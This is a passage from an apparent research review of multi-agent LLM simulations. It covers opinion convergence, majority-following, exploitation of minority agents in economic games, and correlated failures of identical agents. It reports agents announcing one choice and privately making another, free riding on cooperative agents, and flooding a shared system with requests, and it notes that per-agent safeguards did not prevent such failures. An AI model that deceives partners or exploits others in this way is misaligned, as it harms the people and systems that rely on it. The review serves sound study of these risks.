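If b is negative, agents move away from their opponents. On political statements, the fitted weights were:

| Model | Friends (a) | Opponents (b) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Only GPT-4o-mini agents moved noticeably away from opponents, and this effect was about a sixth as strong as the pull of friends. Llama and Gemma agents moved toward their opponents. Social pressure of this kind leads to consensus. Two camps can still form under the formula if the agents' own leanings are strong and opposed, and committed personas provide such leanings.

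The formula predicted an agent's next vote with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, compared with 50% for assuming that no agent changes its vote. Its accuracy was similar (80% to 82%) in groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

El and colleagues sorted the groups into three regimes using the n and c defined above. Indifferent groups have weak views, polarized groups have firm views that cancel out, and groups in consensus have firm views on one side. Over the eight rounds, indifference became rarer and consensus more common. In the fitted model, this happens because there is too little randomness to keep a group undecided, so a small majority tends to grow. The results do not show how common polarization is, because El and colleagues set the boundaries so that each regime would contain about a third of the observations for each model and type of question.

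LLM conversations also become more agreeable as they go on. In the debates that *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) analyzes, a score for agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 in the last three, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

### Agreement without any reason to agree

LLM agents follow a majority even when the choice is meaningless. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) tested ten models on this. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half the agents start with one arbitrary letter and half with another. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks which letter it wants to support. The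 agents have no personas, no memory and no reward for agreeing.

Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If β is 2 and the group is split 60 to 40, then m is 0.2 and an agent joins the majority 69% of the time.

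An even split is unstable when β is greater than 1. If every agent updated at a small majority m, m would become tanh(βm), which is close to βm, so the majority would grow if β were above 1 and shrink if it were below 1. Reaching full agreement quickly takes a larger β, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

The force weakened as groups grew. Llama 3 70B agents could agree in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed in a group of 1,000, though De Marzo and colleagues tested that size only once. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

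In the experiment, the balance of opinion in groups above the size limit kept fluctuating, and agents could not stick to a choice because they could not remember their previous one. A press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes these groups as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. That would be two-camp polarization, which the experiment did not show. The factions appeared because the researchers' program separated the agents by their current choice whenever a group had failed to agree.

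It is not settled why the force weakens. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), agents recognize a large majority in a group of any size but have trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list. However, De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found no major loss of accuracy on simple counting tasks when they made the list longer.

### Drift toward one side

Models prefer certain answers on real topics, and using arbitrary letters as the options removes that preference. When the two options were "Yes" and "No", De Marzo and colleagues found such a strong preference for "Yes" that the formula no longer fitted. A majority force combined with a shared preference would put a whole group at one end of the scale, as Fadel and colleagues observed.

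Other experiments had similar results. In El and colleagues' political discussions, three of the four models drifted to the right. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small individual biases can grow into one-sided group decisions on investments and in AI-based judging. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can also create new biases or overturn existing ones, rather than just amplify what a single agent prefers, and that the effect changes nonlinearly with group size.

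Agreement drift, a shift toward particular positions on the opinion scale, makes it hard to study minorities in a simulation. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), earlier titled *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, varies the size of the minority and the strength of homophily, the tendency of agents to associate with others like themselves. Contact between groups can speed up convergence, while strong homophily limits contact with opposing opinions and can keep a population fragmented.

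A minority of 20% may give up its view because it is outnumbered or because the model was biased toward the majority's position from the start. Running the simulation again with the two positions swapped would help to separate these explanations. If a minority that opposes immigration disappears but a minority of the same size that supports it survives, being outnumbered cannot be the only cause.

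### Simulated networks that do polarize

The main contrary case is *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated thousands of agents that formed their own social network and discussed politics. The agents clustered with others like themselves, formed echo chambers and became polarized in a way that Piao and colleagues consider similar to human polarization.

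This is consistent with the experiments on fixed networks, because an agent that chooses its contacts can avoid opponents, while agents have shown little ability to resist opponents they do hear. In Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose to listen to agents with similar views, and the standard deviation of their opinions was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. But agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 showed no such preference, and letting them choose made almost no difference.

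Instructions can also preserve a division. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) describes two connected communities that started at opposite ends of a scale. Between 38% and 55% of the gap remained when agents on five models had ordinary instructions, but almost all of it remained when they were told to show confirmation bias. Fadel and colleagues' groups converged despite a similar instruction. This may be because only about half of the agents received it and the networks in that study did not keep the two sides apart.

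The largest body of evidence comes from Chirper.ai, a social media platform where every user is an LLM agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 32,000 of these agents and 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents began with a written backstory, and all decided for themselves what to post and whom to follow. They were more likely to follow agents who already posted similar things, and they became more similar to their contacts over time.

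Hashemi and Macy used GPT-4o mini to classify posts about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), then averaged each agent's scores. The averages clustered around −1 and +1, which they interpret as polarization. Some of this clustering may be an artifact, because an agent with a single post about humans can only score −1, 0 or +1.

The political analysis covered 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, of which 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. It compared the follower network with human networks and with networks that Chang and colleagues had asked language models to generate.

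| Measure | Human networks | Chirper.ai | Networks generated by LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between groups, relative to chance | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ties within groups, relative to chance | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| Polarization score | 0.33–0.42 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Assortativity | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The first row suggests that both kinds of LLM network exaggerate political separation, and the second row suggests the same for the generated networks. Assortativity, which measures how similar connected agents are to each other, suggests that both kinds understate the separation.

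The imbalance on Chirper.ai explains some of the conflict. If 84% of agents are liberal and everyone follows others at random, about 74% of ties will connect agents of the same leaning. Even if no tie crossed the political divide, the ratio in the second row could not exceed 1 / 0.74, or about 1.36, which is below the human figure of 1.40. The lower value therefore does not show that these agents mix more than people do. Random following would also give agents mostly liberal contacts, which could raise a score for one-sided connections even if agents had no preference for their own side.

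Chirper.ai is therefore better evidence of a lopsided population with some clustering than of two comparable camps. Hashemi and Macy describe the study as observational, and it has no baseline of agents run alone, so the agents' original backstories may account for much of the division.

### What the evidence supports without a human comparison

A simulation with fixed contacts and ordinary personas probably understates polarization into two camps and exaggerates convergence on one side. If a researcher used one to test whether a policy would turn two halves of a town against each other, a peaceful result would be weak evidence of safety, because most such populations lose their divisions under any policy. A simulation may instead overstate polarization when agents have committed personas, group labels or instructions to show confirmation bias, because the researcher has written the division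 into the prompts. Networks that language models generate may also exaggerate political separation, although different measures give conflicting results.

The answer is only probable because almost none of these studies put people through the same procedure as the agents. Fadel and colleagues compared groups of agents with isolated agents and, like El and colleagues, warn against applying their results to people. De Marzo and colleagues had agents choose between two letters, but compared the size of their largest groups with Dunbar's number, which concerns a different task: it estimates that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. Hashemi and Macy's human figures come from other platforms with a different political balance. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) is an experiment with people, but it mixes them with agents to see how the agents influence shared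 conventions.

People who spent ten rounds reading each other's arguments might also move closer together. A matched test would recruit people with the same range of starting opinions as the agents, give them the same question and the same contacts, and include a group that answers alone. The experiments show how much division agents lose, but until someone runs a matched test, we won't know how much more they lose than people would.

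## Do single-model tests miss the exploitation of a minority?

Single-model tests can miss the exploitation of a minority. An agent that does well among its own copies may lose heavily among agents on other models, because they profit from a habit that its copies shared. But the outnumbered agent does not always lose. A lone agent can exploit four others, though a majority can also make a lone free rider cooperate. There is almost no direct evidence about minorities of simulated people.

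Here, an agent is exploited when others profit from its restraint or effort and it ends up with less than it would have among agents like itself.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

The clearest contrast comes from the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which five diners agree to split the bill equally. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents play this and five other games for ten rounds each. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and were told to maximize their own payoff. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the group, and then made its real choice in private. Afterward, it saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. Each combination of models played each game 20 times.

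An expensive dish gives its diner 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill. A cheap dish gives 5 and adds 2. If k of the five diners order the expensive dish, the payoffs are

cheap dish: 3 − 1.2k

expensive dish: 8 − 1.2k.

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points and lowers the other four diners' scores by 1.2 each, so the group loses 1 point. Each diner earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A lone cheap diner among four expensive ones earns −1.8.

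In single-model groups, Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 each, while GPT and Claude agents earned 2.00. A tester who ran only these three groups would rank Llama first. The results for mixed groups, shown below, are very different. The lone agent announced first in these groups, and the last two columns follow from the payoffs.

| Group | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the other four | Lone agent's expensive orders | Others' expensive orders |
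|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 69% | 100% |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 48% | 100% |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 34% | 3% |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 89% | 8% |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

The payoffs show how often each model ordered the expensive dish. In any round, an expensive order earns 5 points more than a cheap one, and the group's total is 15 − k, where k is the number of expensive orders. With one Llama agent among four Claude agents, the total averaged 10.5, so the group placed an average of 4.5 expensive orders per round. The Llama agent earned an average of 2.60 points less than the Claude agents, so it ordered the expensive dish 52 percentage points less often. Both figures fit only if the Claude agents ordered it practically every time.

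The Llama agent therefore earned almost 3 points less per round than it would have among its own copies, and each Claude agent earned 0.62 more. The single-model groups showed no sign of this. In the group of five Llama agents, nearly all ordered the cheap dish, and in the group of five Claude agents, nearly all ordered the expensive one, so neither group had anyone to exploit or be exploited by.

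The victims can also be the majority. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99, and each Llama agent's payoff fell from 2.99 to 1.95. The number of exploiters still affects how much each victim loses. A diner who always orders the cheap dish earns 1.8 when one other diner orders the expensive dish and −1.8 when four do.

In one exception, two Llama agents earned higher payoffs than the three GPT agents they played with (4.38 against 1.53). Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, although five GPT agents together never ordered it. Shi and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it is a reason not to predict a mixed group's behavior from a simple rule about which model exploits which.

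### Whether misplaced trust explains the losses

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama agents treat an announcement as a commitment and adjust to it, while GPT and Claude agents treat it as cheap talk, a nonbinding message that doesn't directly affect payoffs. When four other agents promise to order the cheap dish, a Llama agent orders it too, and the other four then order the expensive one.

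Some of the reported figures suggest an explanation other than deception for the Llama agent's losses. The rate of deception was 79% for the four GPT agents but only 14% for the four Claude agents, yet the Llama agent lost more to the Claude agents. Since the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, they must usually have announced that they would. The Llama agent still ordered the cheap dish about half the time. Its average trust in them, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five. That is a reasonable rating of how reliably they did what they announced, but it did not show that the agent was losing.

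The explanation also fits all-Llama groups poorly. Their members usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking 98% of their announcements. An agent that ordered the cheap dish only after others promised to do so would not have behaved like this. A simpler explanation is that Llama agents tend to order the cheap dish, and that this tendency weakens but does not disappear when others order the expensive one.

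The remedy depends on which account is right. If misread announcements caused the losses, developers could agree on what an announcement means. If a habit of restraint caused them, honest partners could still exploit the agent even with that agreement. The payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so experience did not correct them.

### Unequal payoffs without a victim

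The gaps were much smaller in three of the other five games, never exceeding 0.62 points. In the Weakest Link game, for example, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that shirks also lowers its own reward.

The other two games had large gaps, but often no exploitation. In the El Farol game, five agents each decide whether to go to a bar. Those who go get 10 points if at most two turn up and lose 5 if more do, while those who stay home get nothing. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as minimal, but their full results include one of 8.51 points, in a group where one Claude agent earned 8.55 and four Llama agents earned 0.04 each. In a group of five Llama agents, each earned only 0.01 because they nearly always stayed home. The Claude agent took a place at the bar that would otherwise have been empty, so its gain didn't reduce the others' earnings.

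The fishing game had similar results. Each of five agents takes up to 5 fish, and if they take more than 15 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets any. Llama agents took about two each when they played together. A lone GPT agent that announced last earned 3.83, nearly twice the Llama agents' 1.98, but the Llama agents earned only slightly less than the 2.05 they had earned among themselves. Four catches of two fish leave room for seven more, so one greedy agent does the others little harm.

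When one Llama agent fished with four Claude agents, the more restrained Llama agent earned 1.43, down from 2.05 when it fished only with its own copies. The Claude agents earned 2.10 each, up from 1.15 with only their own copies. The inequality between the two models was much smaller here than at the bar, but only here did mixing the models leave an agent worse off. A single-model run is therefore a useful baseline, since the payoff gap inside a mixed group cannot show whether anyone is worse off.

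### One cooperative agent in a mixed team

Newer models show the same vulnerability in longer games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) put five agents in a grid world where they could see only their surroundings and could not talk. In one game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean. Cleaning takes time, and an agent scores only for the apples it eats itself. In the other, the agents pick apples in an orchard. A picked apple grows back only if there are other apples nearby, so a patch with no apples left stays empty. Every episode had five trials of up to 400 steps in the same world, and agents could carry notes from one trial to the next.

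Guo and colleagues first tested teams of five copies of the same model, then a mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the river game, the Claude agent kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew from trial to trial, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. The agents that cleaned least gained the most, and the Claude agent earned far less than it did among its copies.

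One restrained agent could not protect the orchard. An all-Claude team kept its orchard alive much longer than any other team, though never for a whole trial, and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other seven single-model teams. In the mixed team, the other agents stripped the patches early, and the Claude agent's return fell to their level. It soon gave up waiting for apples to grow back, writing in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

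A separate experiment suggests why the Claude agent persisted in one game and gave up in the other. Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In the river game, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did in a team with no cooperators, because there was little to eat unless someone cleaned the river. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more regardless of how many cooperators there were. The Claude agent may have kept cleaning because, even with four free riders, it was better off than if the river stayed dirty. The other agents would still be exploiting it, but it would not need to be generous to keep cleaning.

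The evidence is thin because the mixed team played only three episodes of each game, with one world for each of three random seeds. The contrast between the two games is large enough to be interesting, but the exact shares of work could easily change with more runs or different partners.

Exploitation also occurred in single-model teams. In nearly all of them, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. In a team of GPT-6 Luna copies, one agent noted after the second trial that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, while another wrote that it had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten nothing. Starting in different places and seeing different things was enough to push these copies into different roles. At the restaurant table, all five agents faced the same choice with nearly the same information, and copies made the same choice. A single-model test is therefore more likely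 to miss exploitation when the task gives its agents few reasons to behave differently.

### When a majority reforms a defector

A cooperative majority can also change the behavior of an agent that would otherwise exploit it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this with six models in a public goods game. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds, and every token put into the common project returned 0.32 tokens to each agent. In some versions, an elected manager could fine or reward the others.

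Alibaba's Qwen Plus was the least cooperative model. Five Qwen agents never contributed when they could not communicate. When they could send public and private messages, they contributed something 62% of the time and gave an average of 5.7 tokens. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with the same messaging options and no manager, the group's average contribution was 19.5 tokens. Even if every Claude agent always gave all 20 tokens, the Qwen agent must have averaged at least 17.5. A test with only Qwen agents would have greatly overstated the danger of adding one to this group.

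Reform was less reliable in more varied groups. Seyedin and colleagues ran six groups, each with five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell to between 80.5% and 90% in the four groups that included both Qwen Plus and xAI's Grok 3, and both agents' contributions declined toward zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without enforcement can restrain one defector but not two.

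The Grok agent's decline is more worrying. Grok copies rarely contributed when they could not communicate, but when they could exchange messages, they contributed 95% of the time without any manager. Grok would therefore have looked cooperative in a single-model test with communication. In a mixed group without Qwen, the Grok agent also kept contributing, with only a modest decline. It stopped when a persistent free rider was present, even though the other three agents came from more cooperative models. A single-model test could not have revealed this because it contained no free rider.

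However, the rule of one defector but not two is doubtful. Qwen was the only defector in the group without Grok, yet cooperation fell to 85.5%. If the other four agents always gave 20 tokens, the Qwen agent must have given about 5.5 for the group to average 17.1. Each of the four would then end a round with about 27 tokens, and the Qwen agent with about 42. Qwen behaved well among four Claude agents, so the makeup of the majority may matter as much as the number of defectors. Chance may also matter, since Seyedin and colleagues ran each of these unmanaged groups only twice.

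The experiment counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave 1 token scored the same as one that gave 20. This makes the groups look more cooperative than they were. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the mechanism is more informative than the ranking of models.

The manager who protects contributors could also abuse the position. Seyedin and colleagues found that groups made up of copies of one model kept their first elected manager in all 27 later votes, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. The researchers take this as a sign that groups need diversity to hold leaders to account, but the difference is weak evidence. If both kinds of group replaced a manager in one vote out of twelve, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no change in 27 votes.

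### Agents told never to give way

A researcher can add an exploiter to a single-model population by prompting an agent to act as one. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, did this in populations of 104 agents that all ran on the same model. A few agents, five in most experiments, had instructions to hold an extreme position and never change it, while the rest had ordinary personas.

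In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for five rounds and instructed the extremists to keep defecting. They compared each population with the same population without extremists. With extremists present, cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% among GPT-5.5 agents and from 77.9% to 65.4% among GLM-4.7 agents.

The extremists' own defections account for part of that fall. If five of the 104 agents always defected and the others did not react, cooperation among GPT-5.5 agents would fall from 95.4% to 90.8%. It fell to 83.0%, so the ordinary agents' own rate must have dropped to about 87%. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation gives a drop from 78% to about 69%. A few defectors thus made the other agents less cooperative, much as the Qwen agent seems to have done to Grok. The models started at different levels of cooperation, but their ordinary agents'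 cooperation fell by similar amounts.

The effect on opinions looks far larger but is harder to interpret. During a simulated congressional election, average answers on a seven-point scale moved toward the extremists' position by 2.8 to 2.9 points for three models, compared with 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated financial crisis, the shift was 2.80 points with one extremist among 104 agents and 2.83 with ten. One agent's answers can move the average of 104 by at most 0.06 points, so the others must have changed their answers too.

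The extremist may not have changed the agents' opinions. Chen and colleagues measured opinion shifts against a survey taken before the agents interacted and, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, had no comparison run without extremists. The crisis scenario contains mortgage defaults, hidden bank losses and tightening credit, which could alarm agents even without an extremist. If one extremist has the same effect as ten, the shift may have had little to do with extremists. Since LLM agents often drift to one side even when alone, the opinion figures are at best an upper limit on the extremists' influence.

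Prompting some agents to act as extremists gives the population a type it would otherwise lack. It does not show whether such an agent would appear in practice, or how it would behave if it could adapt. An agent that defects in every round is easy to recognize. The Claude agent that ordered the expensive dish among Llama agents had no instruction to defect, only the goal of maximizing its own payoff.

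### Minorities of simulated people

A minority can also be a group of people in a simulated town, such as migrants or members of a small religion. The agents may then all run on the same model and differ only in their personas. The closest evidence is about influence in discussions. In the AAAI conference paper *From Single to Societal*, Li and colleagues gave agents personas of different genders and ethnic groups and had them solve problems together or try to persuade each other. They measured each agent's trustworthiness (how readily others accepted its opinion) and insistence (how firmly it held to that opinion).

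Agents with personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and White people, were less persuasive and gave way more, the opposite of what a history of discrimination would suggest. Agents also conformed more to others who shared their persona.

These two biases can have opposite effects on a minority's influence. Suppose a group of five has one Black persona and four White ones. The Black persona may benefit from being trusted more, but it has nobody from its own group to agree with it, while each White persona has three. The net effect will depend on the size of each bias, and it could change when the minority grows from one agent to two. A simulation could therefore make a minority look either more or less influential than it would be among people.

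Seyedin and colleagues told their agents which model each of the others ran on, and this label made no difference to cooperation. But those groups had an elected manager and already cooperated almost all the time, so there was little room for a label to change anything. A model's name is also a very different label from a person's ethnicity.

Neither experiment measured exploitation of a social minority, because an agent that loses an argument has not necessarily lost anything else. To measure exploitation, a researcher would need to have personas from different groups share something of value, such as wages, housing or a common resource, and record who gains and who loses. The game experiments do record this, but their minorities are models, not social groups.

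Personas alone are also unlikely to reproduce the conditions that make real people exploitable. A migrant worker may accept low pay because of debts, few other job offers or the risk of losing a visa. An agent given only the persona "migrant worker" faces none of these pressures unless the simulation's rules impose them, and if they do, much of the result follows from those rules. A useful check is to swap the group labels while keeping each agent's money, alternatives and bargaining power the same. If the losses follow the label, the model is treating the groups differently. If the same bargaining position loses whichever label it has, the rules put anyone in that position at a disadvantage, and the result is not evidence of prejudice against the minority.

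## When do agents that behave alike fail together?

Agents that behave alike fail together when a task requires them to do different things, or when people rely on them as independent checks on each other. Their similarity helps when they need to give the same answer, as long as that answer is good. A single-model test can therefore exaggerate a failure or hide it, depending on what the task rewards.

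### Matching and keeping apart

The naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues shows both effects. The table gives the chance that two answers match under each reward.

| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies are better than people at matching and worse at keeping apart, and pairs of different models fall in between.

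The models did adjust to the reward. When they only had to name a positive number, 5.8% of their answers were 1, but when they were rewarded for matching, 78.8% were. Their reasoning was also sensible when they were rewarded for differing. A separate model read their written reasoning and found that they were mostly looking for an obscure answer. That works for people because two people rarely pick the same obscure city. Copies of a model probably search in the same way, so they often pick the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced matches by only about 2 percentage points.

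The models could easily list many valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to write such a list and pick from it at random, copies gave the same answer only 12% of the time.

A single-model test therefore overstates how easily agents in a mixed deployment would settle on a common choice and how often they would interfere with each other. Both errors are larger if the agents represent people.

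The first error also appears when agents meet repeatedly and have to settle on a shared name for something. In a standard mathematical model, a population needs a median of 2,076 meetings to do this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that all the single-model populations that reached a convention did so at least twice as fast. In five of them, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first of ten listed names. They matched because each agent started with the same habit of taking the first item, not because they had worked out a convention together. Mixed populations can converge too. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when models from seven families play such a game together, the stronger model's convention takes over.

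### How often identical agents collide

For two copies that each pick option k out of n with probability pₖ, the agreement rate is again

C = p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ².

The sum of (pₖ − 1/n)² over all options equals C − 1/n, and a sum of squares cannot be negative, so the collision probability C is at least 1/n. Two identical agents with nothing to tell them apart therefore collide least often when they choose evenly at random. If one agent chooses this way, the two collide with probability 1/n, whatever the other does. This probability is 8% for months of the year and close to zero for cities. The copies' collision rate of 27% is equivalent to choosing evenly among fewer than four options, and the human rate of 4% to choosing evenly among 25.

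Collisions add up quickly in a group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so on average about 12 pairs would collide at the copies' rate, compared with 3.6 at the rate for different models and 1.8 at the human rate. Avoiding every collision is harder still. If N identical agents choose among K targets, the chance that all of them choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) ... (1 − (N − 1)/K),

which they reach by choosing evenly at random. For ten agents and 100 targets, this is 63%.

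Agents on the same model can make the same choice far more often than chance would predict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on the same model that started building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. If all 30 had chosen at random from 10,000 names, the chance of even one match would have been about 4%.

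*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two copies of a model repeatedly choose among eight balls without communicating. Behaving alike hurts the agents in the competitive half, where an agent takes a ball only if the other agent chose a different one. It helps them in the cooperative half, where both must choose the same ball.

At temperature 0, the copies completed no competitive episodes. They reached for the same ball, saw that they had collided, and both switched to the same new ball. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help, because the agents could not tell from the names which ball each should take. Raising the temperature made the agents act differently on some steps but reduced their success in the cooperative half.

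Another remedy was to have each agent predict its partner's choice and respond to it. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative half, where the agents did not need them, but only about 30% of the time in the competitive half. When an agent predicts what a copy of itself will choose and then changes its own choice, the copy does the same, which makes the prediction wrong.

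Similarity helped once the agents had a rule for dividing the work. Yuan and colleagues told each agent to decide from the scene whether a target needed one agent or several, plan a division of labor for the whole team, and take the part that fitted its own role. Copies tend to produce the same plan, so they can take different parts of it without communicating. Agents given this rule had a success rate of 99.6% across the full test, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other's behavior. Collisions between copies are therefore partly a fault in the task's design, and testers should check whether the deployed agents have roles or job numbers that the test left out.

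The strongest recent models may already use such cues. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests two copies of a model that play a game once without communicating, each knowing that the other runs on the same model. Their score is 0 if they do as well as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing only its own. The best joint result scores 1 and the worst −1. Most of the eleven small open models scored above 0 when the copies had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every kind of game, including those that require players to differ.

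Identical agents cannot beat random choice in a pure game of that kind unless something distinguishes them. The experiment labeled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and the two models may have used those labels, though Sinishaw and colleagues did not test this. The small models did much worse in games between teams. The two strong models did not play those games because of the cost, so their success with one partner may not extend to groups.

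### A second chance that disappears

Collisions can do damage even when no conflict is visible. In Ballestero and colleagues' hiring market, for example, two firms use AI agents that read either CVs or cover letters. Together the firms have jobs for half of all applicants, and half are highly productive. Whichever document it reads, an agent sees a score of 1 for a highly productive applicant or 0 for any other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

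If both agents read CVs, they get the same score for each applicant. The firms fill their jobs by hiring everyone who scores above 0.5. A productive applicant has a 69% chance of scoring that high, and because there are exactly as many jobs as productive applicants, 69% of the hires are productive.

If one agent reads CVs and the other cover letters, each applicant gets two independent chances. The firms can then raise the bar to about 1.05. Each firm rejects a productive applicant 52% of the time, but both reject the same one only 27% of the time (0.52²), so 73% of productive applicants get a job. Unproductive applicants also need only one firm to accept them, but the higher bar keeps 73% of them out.

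A test of a single agent would give the same accuracy in both cases, so a tester would see the loss only by looking at the two firms together.

### Crowding in repeated games

A shared history might help copies spread out, since they can see which choices were crowded before. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this in the minority game, where an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. Winners gain 1 point and losers lose 1. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All saw which side had won the last three rounds.

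Chong and colleagues first worked out what should happen if the stronger agents all followed the same rule. Suppose each weaker agent leans toward one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of the players are stronger agents, the average net vote for the favored side is

D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While D is positive, the weaker agents make up the losing majority and the stronger ones tend to win. When D turns negative, the stronger agents have themselves become the majority on the other side. The switch comes at

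f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737. With these values, the switch happens at a share of 14%, which is between one and two agents out of eleven. If the model is more reliable (a higher q), the switch happens at a smaller share.

The results roughly followed this pattern. A single stronger agent earned 0.11 points more per round than the weaker agents. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six earned 0.33 points less than the weaker agents. But the single agent's lead was smaller than its standard error of 0.13, and each condition had only one to three runs. The loss with six is also weak evidence about skill, because six of the eleven agents are a majority and would lose whenever they all chose the same side.

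The single-model groups are easier to interpret. Eleven players who flipped coins would each lose an average of 0.25 points per round, and the best possible split, five against six, would reduce the average loss to 0.09. The weaker agents lost 0.26, about the same as coin flips, and the stronger agents lost 0.40. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also found that LLM agents competing for limited capacity coordinate no better than simple baselines.

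Crowding can stop a system almost completely. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include this kind of overuse among 15 risks that arise when agents interact. They tested each risk in a small simulated workflow and found that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent such failures.

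These single-model results may be realistic if most companies buy the same leading model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### How many reviewers a panel is worth

When several agents check the same work, the value of the extra checks depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated.

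Suppose each of n reviewers makes an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is r. The average of their verdicts then has an error variance of

σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For m independent reviewers, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

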